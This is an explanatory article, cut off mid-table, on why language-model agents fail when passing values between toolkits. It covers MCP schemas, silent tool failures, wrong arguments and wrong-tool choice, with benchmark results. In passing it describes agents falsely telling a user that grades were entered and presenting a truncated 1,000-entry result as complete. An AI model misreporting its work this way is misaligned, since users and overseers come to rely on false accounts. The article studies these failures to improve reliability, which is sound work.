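# Reliability of language-model agents that work across several toolkits

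## Agents, toolkits and plans that cross between them

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that generates text, chooses what to do next and other software does it. People use agents to sort email, edit files, query databases and update business records. Much of this work needs more than one application. Sending a sales report, for example, may require a figure from a database, a document to put it in and a recipient from an address book. Each application offers agents its own set of functions, with its own names and formats. An agent's reliability on such work therefore depends partly on the model and partly on what happens to a value when it moves between applications.

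### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as a search of a mailbox. The model can only write text, so it uses a tool by writing a tool call, which gives the function's name and the values for its arguments in a fixed format. The harness, the software around the model, recognises the call, executes it and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes another call, and the loop runs until the model stops calling tools.

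The harness also has to supply the agent's memory. A model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so the harness resends the instructions, the tool descriptions and all past actions at every turn, as Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains. Everything must fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can read when it chooses its next action. According to Anthropic, models recall information from the window less accurately as it fills up.

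Harness designers handle these matters differently, and their choices affect what the same model can achieve. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the harness behind the Toolathlon benchmark. It adapts a standard software kit whose loop ended when a tool call went wrong, so that the model instead receives the error message and can continue. The harness cuts any tool result longer than 100,000 characters and gives the model a separate tool for paging through the rest. If the context still overflows, the harness clears everything except the user's request and a preview of the last ten turns, though the agent can search the cleared history. A run ends when the model calls a "done" tool or replies without calling any tool, and the model cannot resume if it stops too early.

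### Toolkits and the Model Context Protocol

For each tool, the model receives a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema. The schema formally lists the arguments the tool accepts, their types and which are required. A toolkit is a set of tools from one provider or application that share its conventions and stored data. For example, an email server's tools form one toolkit and a database's tools form another.

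Connecting agents to toolkits used to take separate work for each pairing. *MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "M×N integration problem", because each of M agents needs a connection to each of N tools. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common standard for these connections, and a toolkit that follows it is called an MCP server. The tools section of the current specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026) defines two basic requests. The harness sends `tools/list` to get the names, descriptions and schemas of a server's tools, and `tools/call` to run one of them.

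Glama's *canvas_submit_grade*, an entry in an online directory of MCP servers, gives the schema of a real tool. The tool enters a grade in Canvas, a system that universities use to run courses. It requires a course, an assignment, a student and a grade, and accepts an optional comment. With invented numbers, and without the metadata that accompanies every request, a call looks like this:

```json
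{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "canvas_submit_grade",
    "arguments": {
      "course_id": 12,
      "assignment_id": 87,
      "user_id": 5031,
      "grade": 10
    }
  }
}
```

MCP standardizes the outer structure of this message, so a harness that can send it to Canvas can send one like it to a mail server or a weather service. The protocol does not define what the arguments mean. Glama lists `user_id` as "ID of the student", which leaves open whether Canvas expects a university registration number, a login name or an internal Canvas number. An agent can therefore supply the wrong kind of identifier in a well-formed call.

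The MCP specification does not prescribe units either. Two of its example weather tools happen to use different ones. One returns a line of text with the temperature in Fahrenheit, and the other returns a bare number that only a note in its output schema identifies as Celsius. Output schemas are optional, so a toolkit may also return plain text and leave the model to work out its structure. Tool names need to be unique only within one server. If two servers each have a tool called `search`, the harness has to tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix.

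The protocol reports errors in two ways. A malformed request, or a request for a tool that does not exist, produces a protocol error. A problem inside the tool, such as a departure date in the past, comes back as an ordinary result with the flag `isError` set to true, and the specification recommends passing it to the model so that the model can correct the call. The toolkit's developer decides what counts as a problem and how to word the message. Similarly, servers must control access, but each application has its own rules about who may do what. The words "teacher only" are all that the grade tool's description includes about permissions.

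The protocol also relies on the toolkits and the model to keep information between calls. The revision of July 2026 removed sessions, which had let a server link one request to the next (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs continuity now returns an identifier. In the specification's example, a shopping tool creates a basket and returns the code `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model must include that code in every later call that adds an item.

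### A worked example: grading homework

One of the tasks that Li and colleagues built for Toolathlon requires the agent to work across several toolkits. A teacher asks the agent to go through the email submissions for "homework2", download the attached Python files, and run each one in the terminal. The agent should then enter a grade in Canvas, giving 10 if the student's program is correct and 0 otherwise. The homework requirements are in `assignments/homework2.md`, and the students' Canvas IDs are in `student_canvas_ids.csv`. If a student has submitted more than once, only the latest submission counts.

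The benchmark has a separate MCP server for each of the four applications, and nobody designed these servers to work together. Li and colleagues wrote the email server themselves, took the file-system server from MCP's public code repository, and adapted the terminal and Canvas servers from other developers' projects.

The table lists the steps, the earlier steps that each one needs, and every value that arrives from another toolkit.

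| Step | Toolkit | Needs | Value from another toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the homework requirements | File system | – | – |
| 2. Find the submission emails, with senders and dates | Email | – | – |
| 3. Pick each student's latest email and save the attachment | Email | 2 | – |
| 4. Run the saved program | Terminal | 3 | Location of the file, from email |
| 5. Look up the student's Canvas ID | File system | 2 | Sender's name or address, from email |
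| 6. Find the course and the assignment | Canvas | – | – |
| 7. Enter 10 or 0 | Canvas | 1, 4, 5, 6 | Requirements and Canvas ID, from the file system; outcome of the run, from the terminal |

The requirements pass between toolkits once. The file's location, the sender's identity, the outcome of the run and the Canvas ID each pass once per student, so a class of thirty produces 120 such handovers. In most of them the value has to change form. For example, a sender's address has to become a row in a table, and terminal output has to become a grade of 10 or 0. No tool in the list performs these conversions, so the model does them by reading one result and writing the next call.

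An agent could instead read the table of IDs with a terminal command, or write a short script that runs all thirty programs at once. Anthropic describes agents that write code to pass results from one tool to the next, so that only the code's final output enters the context window. Such a script reduces the number of calls and the amount of text that the model has to copy correctly, but it still has to match senders to IDs. Toolathlon allows any of these routes because its scripts check the final state, meaning the records left in the applications when the agent stops.

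### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study dependable computer systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though people ordinarily call all three "errors". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In an agent, a fault produces a wrong value or state, which may or may not spoil the final outcome.

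Suppose the mail server lists the oldest messages first, but the agent assumes the newest come first. That assumption is the fault. If every student has submitted only once, it does no harm, and Avižienis and colleagues would call the fault dormant. If one student has submitted twice, the agent saves the outdated program and treats it as the student's homework, which is an error. If the old program crashes where the new one works, Canvas ends up with a 0 instead of a 10, and the task has failed. If both programs work, the student gets the right grade from the wrong file, and a check of the final state cannot detect the error.

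The word "adjudged" matters because the sequence of events does not settle whether to blame the agent for guessing the order or the mail server's developer for not documenting it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply the same vocabulary to agents and accordingly describe a fault as a candidate cause. They also point out that an agent can recover from an error such as a malformed call. If the agent puts a student's name where Canvas expects a number, Canvas may reject the call, and the agent can look up the number and try again, avoiding a failure.

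An error message does not always mean that the agent has made a mistake. In the homework task, some students' programs are supposed to crash. If the terminal shows that a program stopped on a faulty line, the agent should enter a 0. If the terminal shows that the file cannot be found, the agent has probably saved or named it wrongly, and a 0 would penalize the student for the agent's mistake. The model receives both messages through the same channel.

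### What counts as a cross-toolkit task

A cross-toolkit task needs tools from at least two toolkits and uses the output of one in another. Some writers define the term more broadly. *AppCopilot* (2025), a paper on agents that operate mobile phones, counts any task whose actions involve the functions or data of two or more independent applications. That definition would include a request for tomorrow's weather and today's share prices, although neither answer depends on the other. The narrower definition excludes it because no value passes between the toolkits, so no error can occur in the transfer.

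Guo and colleagues built this distinction into their benchmark. They sort its 600 tasks by whether they use one server or several, and by whether they require a single call, several independent calls, or a sequence in which later calls depend on earlier ones. The tasks with several servers and dependent calls are closest to the homework example. They still differ from it because the benchmark includes only servers that keep no state between tasks, whereas a grade entered in Canvas stays there.

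A task's length is separate from how often it crosses between toolkits. An agent that corrects five hundred records in a single database has a long task with no crossings, while copying a phone number from an email into a calendar takes two calls and crosses once. Length is also hard to define. Wang, Wen and colleagues discuss a run with 98 agent actions over 22 minutes that made only two changes to the outside world, and argue that no single count of steps captures what makes a task long. They add that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. A high step count may therefore result from an agent's difficulties, which makes it harder to use the count to explain them.

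A long list of available tools does not by itself make a task cross-toolkit. Agents commonly see far more tools than they need. Li and colleagues report between 28 and 128 per task in Toolathlon, and *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds ten irrelevant servers to every task, which brings in more than a hundred extra tools. The extra tools make it harder to choose the right one, but if the task needs only one toolkit, the agent never has to carry a value from one toolkit to another. Real cross-toolkit tasks usually involve both difficulties, because each additional toolkit includes tools the task doesn't need.

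Using several agents creates further problems. In the arrangement Anthropic describes, a main agent hands parts of a job to sub-agents, each with its own context window, and each sub-agent returns a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those summaries can omit information even if every agent uses the same toolkit. A single agent that grades the homework avoids this problem because it doesn't pass summaries to other agents, but it still has to reconcile four toolkits.

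Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all, and reliability is whether it does the task each time. Measures such as pass^k, the chance of success in all of k attempts, are meant to capture reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a highly capable system can be unreliable, and that a less capable one can be highly reliable within its range.

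## Mismatched interfaces and tool results that are wrong without saying so

An interface mismatch occurs when two toolkits represent or handle the same thing differently, so that one cannot use the other's output as it stands. Some mismatches cause a rejected call, which the agent can correct. For example, Canvas may reject a call that gives a student's email address instead of a numeric ID. Other mismatches produce no error message, and the agent continues its plan with a wrong value.

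### Kinds of interface mismatch

The table gives an invented pair of calls for each kind of mismatch. In every row the agent has to combine the two.

| Mismatch | One call | The other call | Result if the agent overlooks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Email search returns the sender `ana@example.edu` | Canvas needs user `5031` to enter a grade | Canvas rejects the address, or the agent guesses a number |
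| Types and units | Terminal prints a test score of `80`, a percentage | Canvas takes points out of 10 | Canvas records 80 points |
| Dates and time zones | Email gives `2026-03-03 23:30`, New York time | Canvas gives a deadline of `2026-03-04T00:00Z`, in UTC | A submission four and a half hours late looks punctual |
| Pagination and truncation | Canvas lists the first 10 of 30 students | Email sends each listed student a reminder | Twenty students get no reminder |
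| Default values | Email search covers only the inbox by default | Canvas enters 0 for students with no submission | A student whose email is in another folder gets a 0 |
| Dropped fields | Address book returns names without the optional email addresses | Email needs an address | The agent guesses the address |
| Permissions | Canvas, under an assistant's account, lists 18 students | File system returns a register of 30 | Twelve students seem to have left the course |
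| Error signals | Database search returns an empty list after losing its connection | Email tells the manager that no invoices are unpaid | The manager gets a false report |

Working software contains many such mismatches, and they can arise even within a single organisation's services. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) describes one in Reactome, a database of biological pathways. Some Reactome operations identify species by codes from a public taxonomy, such as 9606, while its species comparison needs Reactome's own numbers, such as 48892. Both are integers, so a program cannot tell from their form which system they belong to. Small differences in spelling can matter too. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) describes a note-keeping server that found content under the path `part-of`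 but returned an empty result for `part_of`.

Errors occur when a tool returns a number without its unit. Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity, returns values without a label showing which of two common units they use. In another database, ChIP-Atlas, a score is −10 log₁₀ *q*, where *q* is a measure of statistical significance. A score of 500 therefore means that *q* is 10⁻⁵⁰, but Singh and colleagues saw an agent read that score as a raw count.

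Lists may lose items at several points before they reach an agent. Canvas returns ten items at a time by default, according to the *Pagination* documentation from Instructure, which makes Canvas. The address of the next page is in the `Link` header, separate from the list, so an MCP server that forwards only the list drops the sign that more items exist. GitHub's *About pagination* describes a similar header, but the parameters in its links vary by type of request, so an agent can't always get the next page by adding one to a page number.

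The harness can also shorten a result after the toolkit returns it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) reports on 720 runs of a deployed harness that kept only the beginning of long results. The harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, and every cut broke the result's structure. In the shortened results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls and another in only 4.7%.

Agents use many toolkits through a wrapper, a layer of software that turns an application programming interface (API) into tools. Reactome's search groups similar results by default, and the wrapper that Singh and colleagues tested offers no way to turn this off. The API for BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, supplies accession numbers that would let an agent find the same genome in another database, but the wrapper drops them.

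*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that an agent cannot fix a permission denial, so it should stop and tell the user. But if a server simply leaves out records that the account is not allowed to see, the agent has no denial to report. A misleading error code can also prompt the wrong response. Owotogbe and colleagues describe a case in which a request for a nonexistent prompt produced the code for an internal server error. An agent might reasonably retry after an internal error, whereas after a "not found" error it would have reason to check the name.

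### Silent failures

A silent failure is a tool call that returns a wrong, partial or irrelevant result with no error message. Singh and colleagues set three conditions: the call appears to succeed, the information is insufficient for the intended task, and the agent or user receives no adequate notice of the limitation. "Failure" here refers to the tool's service, not to the outcome of the task.

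An explicit error tells the agent that something went wrong, but an empty result can be either correct or a silent failure. If a student has sent no homework, a search for that student's homework emails should return an empty list. A search of the wrong folder also returns an empty list, even if the student submitted it. The agent cannot tell these cases apart from the response alone, but it could check by searching the same folder for a message it knows exists.

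Some wrong values come from the model rather than from a tool. If an agent enters a student ID that appears in no tool result, file or instruction, the model has made it up, and repairing the toolkit would not prevent the mistake. The record of the run usually shows whether the tool or the model introduced the error, since it contains both what the tool returned and what the model wrote next.

Suppose a search finds 340 records, returns 100 of them and gives no sign that the others exist. Every returned record is accurate, and the tool may be working as its developer intended. The result is sufficient if the user asked whether a certain customer is in the database and that customer is among the 100, but it is a silent failure if the user asked for total sales, because the agent will report too low a figure.

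Where the tool discloses the limit also matters. If the response includes the total of 340 or a link to the next page, overlooking it is the agent's mistake. A note in the developer's documentation doesn't help if the model never sees it. Canvas's original response discloses the further pages in its `Link` header, but a server that removes the header makes the failure silent.

Agents may not fetch the rest of a long response even when they can. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined logs from software that connects coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor to seven online services. Every time a response exceeded the agent's length limit, the agent moved on without asking for a second part. The logs come from a single deployment, and no other team has confirmed the result.

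### The ToolUniverse audit

Singh and colleagues searched systematically for silent failures in ToolUniverse, a platform that gives agents access to scientific databases and software. They sampled 63 resources and report results for the 15 they checked by hand, which ToolUniverse offers through 104 tools.

The researchers first had an AI agent, Cursor running Gemini 3 Flash, compare each resource's website, API, documentation and bug reports to find places where information might go missing. To test each suspected problem, they gave a second agent, running Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a request to carry out through ToolUniverse. One request asked for the disorder score of each part of a protein and a list of every field the tool returned. The requests did not ask the agent to judge whether its results were complete, because the researchers wanted to see how it behaved without a warning. They ran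 four more requests on the same point if the first exposed a failure, and two more if it did not. Cursor graded the runs, and two of the researchers then reviewed 198 test cases and confirmed 91 failures.

Missing data or fields accounted for 38 cases, and problems with search, filtering or ranking for 20. An entire function was missing in eight cases, six involved mismatched, incorrect or ambiguous data, five involved misinterpretation by the agent, and four involved poor error handling or a false report of success. A case could count under more than one heading. The researchers traced 52 failures to APIs and 25 to wrappers. They could not classify three of the remaining 14.

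The agent sometimes made a partial result worse by presenting it as complete, which Singh and colleagues call "silent amplification". EMDB, an archive of structures from electron microscopy, has more than 61,000 entries, but its search tool returns at most 1,000. An agent that describes those 1,000 as all the matching entries makes a false scientific claim because of a software limit.

The 91 confirmed cases are 46% of those reviewed, but this is not an estimate of how often tools fail silently, because the researchers tested places where they already suspected a problem, and comparing websites with APIs was bound to turn up gaps in APIs. The paper also describes the choice of the 15 resources as random in one passage and as based on documented candidate failures in another. The count includes functions that exist on a website but not in the API, where the agent has no tool to call and so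 receives no wrong result.

Singh and colleagues propose seven remedies, none of which they tested:

- measures of whether a result keeps its context and meaning, in place of a simple record of success or failure;
- automated tests for completeness, sources and qualifications;
- warnings during a run when a call reaches a known limit;
- wrappers and agents that carry such limits through to the final answer;
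- checks of each tool's configuration at deployment and at regular intervals afterwards;
- machine-readable statements of what a tool leaves out and how it ranks results;
- shared monitoring of bugs and updates across a collection of tools.

Similar failures occur outside biology. Owotogbe and colleagues classified 833 bug discussions from public MCP server projects and found servers that returned a well-formed success message after the underlying tool had failed. They also surveyed 55 developers, and 67% had encountered faults in passing on a tool's result, which include missing results as well as false successes. They advise developers to use MCP's error flag for failures inside a tool and to test the content of responses as well as their structure.

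### How wrong arguments arise

A bad result from one tool can become a bad argument for the next. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, examined runs of ToolLLaMA, a model trained to call tools, and sorted its mistakes with parameters into five categories:

- Missing information: the call leaves out something that the task needs.
- Redundant information: the call adds a restriction that the user did not ask for, such as a limit on the number of results.
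- Hallucinated name: the call includes a parameter that the tool does not have.
- Task deviation: the value does not fit the request, such as the region "US" when the user asked about Australia.
- Specification mismatch: the value has the wrong type, range or format, such as "Australia" where the tool requires an abbreviation.

Redundant information and task deviation are the most likely to pass without an error message, because the tool can still run.

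The researchers then looked for the sources of these mistakes. They collected 600 runs for each of four models and altered one of three inputs: the tool's documentation, the user's request, or the result of an earlier tool. They applied 15 alterations in all and compared the new arguments with the original ones.

Removing a detail from the user's request had the largest effect, causing task deviation in 42% to 59% of runs. The models tended to supply their own value for the missing detail. Giving the wrong data type in the documentation led to specification mismatches in 21% to 24% of runs, compared with at most 7% under any other alteration. Hallucinated names stayed below 4% throughout, and Xiong and colleagues attribute them mainly to the models themselves.

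The experiment that altered earlier tool results most closely resembles what happens between toolkits. The researchers renamed fields, added `ID_` to the front of identifiers and corrupted the format. Task deviation under these changes ranged from under 1% for ToolLLaMA-v2 to about 20% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, however, the rate was about the same when field names became meaningless (18%) as when only their capitalization style changed (19%). Much of that deviation may therefore be ordinary variation between runs, but the comparison has no unaltered reruns to measure it.

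All four models are now old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the failure categories remain useful. Reviewers for *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that uses real MCP servers, check tool calls for wrong dates, entities and query filters.

### What schemas can and cannot check

A validator is a program that compares a call with the tool's schema before the tool runs. The one in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) checks that the tool exists, that the argument names match the schema, that no required argument is missing, and that each value has the right type. Such a validator would reject a call with a hallucinated name, a missing student ID or a word in place of a number. But it would accept a call with the wrong student's ID, because that value has the right type.

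Stricter rules can catch more errors. A schema can require one date format or list the permitted values, and a prefix such as `canvas_user:` could stop an agent from supplying a university registration number. *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for improving tool calls, adds a language model that checks whether values are plausible, such as whether an interest rate lies between 0 and 1. The model accepts a value when uncertain. Canvas could also check that the student takes the course, but a classmate's ID would still pass all of these checks.

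Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, measured this kind of mistake on 60 tasks with easily confused targets, such as two people called Alex. Across five models, the agents always chose the right tool, but those that acted without first working out which target was meant picked the wrong person, document or record in 24% to 26% of runs. Agents that had to identify the target before acting made no such mistakes, but they completed fewer tasks because they held back when a request was ambiguous. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the error rate would probably be lower in ordinary work.

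Some systems enforce the schema as the model generates a call, so the call cannot be malformed. This helps only if the model would otherwise produce malformed calls. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that for Llama and Mistral models whose calls were already valid, the restriction changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points.

Schemas for results have the same limits. In the collection of Owotogbe and colleagues, one server's response failed validation because a creation date had the wrong format. In another project, the interface allowed a text field to be empty, and a later step broke because its code assumed the field would contain text. An incomplete result can also pass validation. For example, a list of ten students is a valid list even if the class has thirty.

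A correct call can change after validation. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes adapters that fill in defaults or rewrite arguments just before the tool runs. If an adapter changes what a parameter means, the tool can perform the wrong operation even though the call satisfied the schema.

### Whether a capable model can translate for itself

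Language models are good at converting formats, so mismatches might matter less as models improve. A model can rewrite a date, match `userId` to `user_id` or convert Fahrenheit to Celsius without special software.

Recent experiments partly support this. Petrova and colleagues gave five models a description of a software problem and a list of files, and asked which file contained the relevant code. Claude Opus 4.7 chose correctly 94% of the time, and moving the correct file towards the top of the list made almost no difference. The list always included the correct file, so the result shows that the model could cope with an unhelpful order when the right file was there.

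Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted tool faults into simulated applications and ran six models from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. In one condition, a tool rejected a call as if a parameter had been renamed. Agents treated this as a problem in 91.2% of trials, and 59.2% of trials ended in the same state as a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time, so the renaming had little clear effect on the outcome.

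The agents did much worse without an error message. When a tool returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing, they treated it as a problem in 58.8% of trials. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked properly, so some of the correct detections may have been due to chance. Kraishan then told two of the models to check every result, but their detection rate did not improve.

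Stronger models may be better at spotting implausible values, but a price that is 20% too high can look reasonable. Most of the failures in the ToolUniverse audit also arose before the result reached the model. A model cannot convert a value whose unit it doesn't know, or grade a student whose name it never received, unless it finds the information elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues observed models calling another tool to fill in details missing from a request. In the Canvas case, an agent could compare the ten names it received with the class register and ask for the next page, if the server provides a way to do so.

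## Choosing the wrong tool

An agent can convert a date or an identifier correctly and still fail because it sends the value to the wrong tool. The developer of a single toolkit usually gives each tool a distinct job, but an agent connected to several toolkits may find three or four tools that all seem to look up a person, when only one can reach the record it needs.

### What counts as a wrong tool

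Wrong-tool selection occurs when an agent calls a tool that exists but cannot properly do the intended step, whatever arguments the agent passes. Four other mistakes are easy to confuse with it, and the table illustrates all five with invented details from the homework task.

| Mistake | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent writes "10/10" with a Canvas tool for comments | Canvas shows a comment but no grade |
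| Nonexistent tool | The agent calls `canvas_set_grade`, which Canvas's server does not have | The server returns a protocol error |
| Right tool, too early | The agent enters a grade before running the program | Canvas accepts a guess |
| Right tool, wrong arguments | The agent enters the grade for a classmate | Canvas accepts the grade |
| No tool | The agent tells the teacher that the grades are in, without entering any | Canvas stays unchanged |

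Only a call to a nonexistent tool is sure to produce an error message. A premature call may also produce one if the agent still lacks an argument that the tool requires.

Researchers classify these errors differently. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, count every departure from the expected next tool as a wrong-tool call, even when the task needs the called tool later. Calling no tool is not always a mistake. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TOOLMATH*, found that GPT-5 answered 99.2% of their mathematics questions correctly while calling a tool on only 3.9% of them. However, an agent must call a tool to complete a task such as entering a grade in Canvas.

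Many steps have more than one right tool. In the homework task, the agent can read the table of student IDs with a file-system tool or a terminal command, but a benchmark that lists only the first would count the second as an error. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, therefore call any tool that fulfils the user's request "satisfactory" and the one listed in the benchmark the "ground-truth tool". In their experiments, they used fixed rules and a language model to judge whether a tool was satisfactory, and these judgments matched human ones in 93% of 200 audited cases.

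Yeon and colleagues judge each tool against a single request, but in a longer plan a tool also has to supply what the next toolkit needs. An address-book search that returns only names works if the user asks who is in the class, but it is the wrong tool if the agent must then email the students. The agent also needs permission to use the tool. One of the paper's examples is a tool that can list sent mail but needs administrator rights, and an agent acting for an ordinary user should not choose it.

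### How several toolkits create look-alikes

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the latest contract with a customer. The agent has toolkits for an email server, a shared drive, a customer database and a calendar, each with its own search tool. The toolkits' developers worked separately, so the description of each search tool explains what it does but not how it differs from the others.

If there are too many tools to show the model at once, the harness first makes a shortlist. A retriever scores each tool's name and description against the request and keeps the highest-scoring tools. Keyword retrievers such as BM25 look for shared words and give more weight to rare ones. Embedding retrievers turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists, so they can match texts that have no words in common. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026)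 tested both kinds on MetaTool, a benchmark where one tool for questions about time dilation is named `reflect_notes`. BM25 ranked the right tool first for 33% of requests, and the better of two embedding retrievers did so for 60%.

Both methods favor tools that resemble the request. For the contract request, even a good retriever will drop a currency converter and keep all four search tools. As a result, tools that the model could confuse with one another make up a larger share of the shortlist than of the full list.

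The model then has to choose a tool, normally without seeing any tool's code. If signed contracts are on the drive and the email server has only drafts, but neither tool's description mentions this, even a careful reader of the descriptions would have to guess where to find the signed contracts. A search of the email server will probably return a draft. This failure is silent, and the model can pass the draft's figures to the next toolkit as if they were final.

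### Experiments with distractors

Adding tools makes the list longer and usually also adds similar tools. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects. Its 400 requests omit details from earlier conversations, and the model has to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. The researchers offered the right tool alone, then with one or four distractors, drawn either at random or from the tools closest in meaning to the right one.

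| Distractors | Right tool chosen, random distractors | Right tool chosen, similar distractors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| One | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Four | 93.5% | 69.75% |

Adding four unrelated tools made almost no difference, while adding one similar tool reduced accuracy by more than 16 percentage points. Without distractors, the model had only one tool, so the 5.5% of mistakes it made must have been failures to call the tool or unusable calls, rather than wrong choices.

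Similar tools also seemed to make the arguments less accurate. Among calls that used the right tool, the score for correct arguments fell from 29.9 to 22.6 out of 100 when four similar distractors were present. Even with no distractors, only about 18% of calls had the right tool and entirely correct arguments, so wrong arguments were much more common than wrong tools.

These results probably overstate the problem for current agents. Shen and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024, and they counted only one tool as correct for each request. The more similar a distractor is to that tool, the more likely it is to work too, but choosing it would still count as an error.

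Choi and colleagues tested newer models, using distractors at five levels of similarity to the right tools. They turned the steps of worked solutions to mathematics problems into more than 12,000 small Python functions, and gave models the functions for a problem with or without distractors. The least similar distractors came from a different branch of mathematics, and the most similar shared keywords with the right tools.

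With five distractors from the same branch of mathematics, GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost at most 0.6 points and stayed above 97%. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, fell from 57.9% to 55.3%. GPT-5 and Gemini seldom called a tool, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they choose one. Claude's result is more informative because it used tools on about two-thirds of the questions. On those questions, its accuracy was 97.9% without distractors and 96.5% with them.

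Making the distractors more similar had no consistent effect on the older models. Choi and colleagues measured how many of a model's correct answers remained correct after they added distractors. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 94% at the lowest similarity to 87% at the highest. It stayed near 90% for GPT-4o-mini and rose from 66% to 73% for Llama3-8B. The number of dependent steps mattered more. In one breakdown for GPT-4o-mini, accuracy with only the right tools available fell from 88% on two-step problems to 60% on six-step problems, and adding fifty of the most similar distractors barely changed either figure.

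The two benchmarks give conflicting results partly because they score different things. Shen and colleagues scored a single choice. Choi and colleagues scored the final answer, so a model could try a function, see an unhelpful result and choose another. An agent can recover from a wrong search in the same way, but it may not be able to recover from sending an email with the wrong tool.

### How many tools to show

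A short list of tools has fewer distractors but is more likely to leave out the right tool. Repantis and colleagues at Meta measured both effects. They pooled 370 functions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark, and ranked them with BM25. They then showed the top of the ranking to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to pick exactly one function. In one version, a small program trained by reinforcement learning went down the ranking and decided after each tool whether to stop. The table gives the results for 120 requests.

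| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Chosen when on the list | Chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average, varying by request | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The percentages in the third column, which Repantis and colleagues emphasize, refer to different sets of requests. The variable list beats the list of five by six points there, but the list of five included the right tool for more of the difficult requests, and Claude's mistakes on them lowered that list's average. The list of five did better on the 23 requests for which BM25 had ranked the right tool second to fifth, where distractors did most harm. Claude chose correctly from five tools on 60.9% of these requests. The variable list included the right tool for 62.3% of them, and Claude then chose it 76.8% of the time, or about 48% overall.

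The researchers trained their program with a measure called Bits-over-Random:

BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is the share of requests for which the right tool is on the list, and P_rand is the share that a random list of the same length would achieve. For a list of K tools out of N, with one right tool, P_rand is K/N. By this measure, the single-tool list scores log₂(0.65 ÷ (1/370)), or about 7.9 bits, and the list of five scores about 6.0 bits. The single tool scores higher although it leads to fewer correct choices. According to the paper, the measure rewards selectivity, so a developer who wants the most completed tasks would also need to check the last column of the table.

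The setup may also exaggerate Claude's errors. The pool includes functions called `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, but the scoring accepts only one function per request. The experiment also did not let Claude decline all the tools it was shown, which an agent can do in practice.

Longer lists can still omit the right tool. In a test with tools from ToolBench, another benchmark, the candidates for each request were the right tool and 49 look-alikes. The top five candidates included the right tool for 64.7% of requests, and the top twenty included it for 77.3%.

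### Filtering by what a tool needs and produces

Similarity to the request does not reveal whether the agent needs a tool at the current step. If a user asks an agent to move a dentist appointment to 4 pm, the tools for creating, reading, updating and deleting events are all relevant. Babu and Iyer propose a filter that relies instead on a short contract for each tool, which lists the information the tool requires and the information it produces. For the dentist appointment, the filter works as follows:

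1. It starts from what the agent already knows, which is the date, a description of the event and the new time.
2. It finds every tool whose requirements are met and adds what that tool would produce. `search_events`, for example, would produce an event ID.
3. It repeats this with the enlarged set of information until some sequence of tools reaches the goal, an updated event.
4. It takes the shortest such sequence, `search_events` followed by `update_event`, and shows the model only the first tool.
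5. Once the event ID has arrived, it repeats the search and shows `update_event`.

Babu and Iyer tested the filter on 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. They invented 100 tools and prepared the outputs in advance, so no real service could affect the results. The registry included five kinds of distractor:

- relevant but wrong tools, such as `create_event` when the user wants to change an existing event;
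- premature tools, such as `update_event` before the agent has an event ID;
- near-duplicates, such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`;
- risky tools, such as those that send, delete or share something;
- tools from unrelated fields, such as payments and security.

Four models attempted every task under six methods of choosing which tools to show. The table gives averages across the models.

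| Method | Tools shown per step | Tasks completed | Wrong-tool calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
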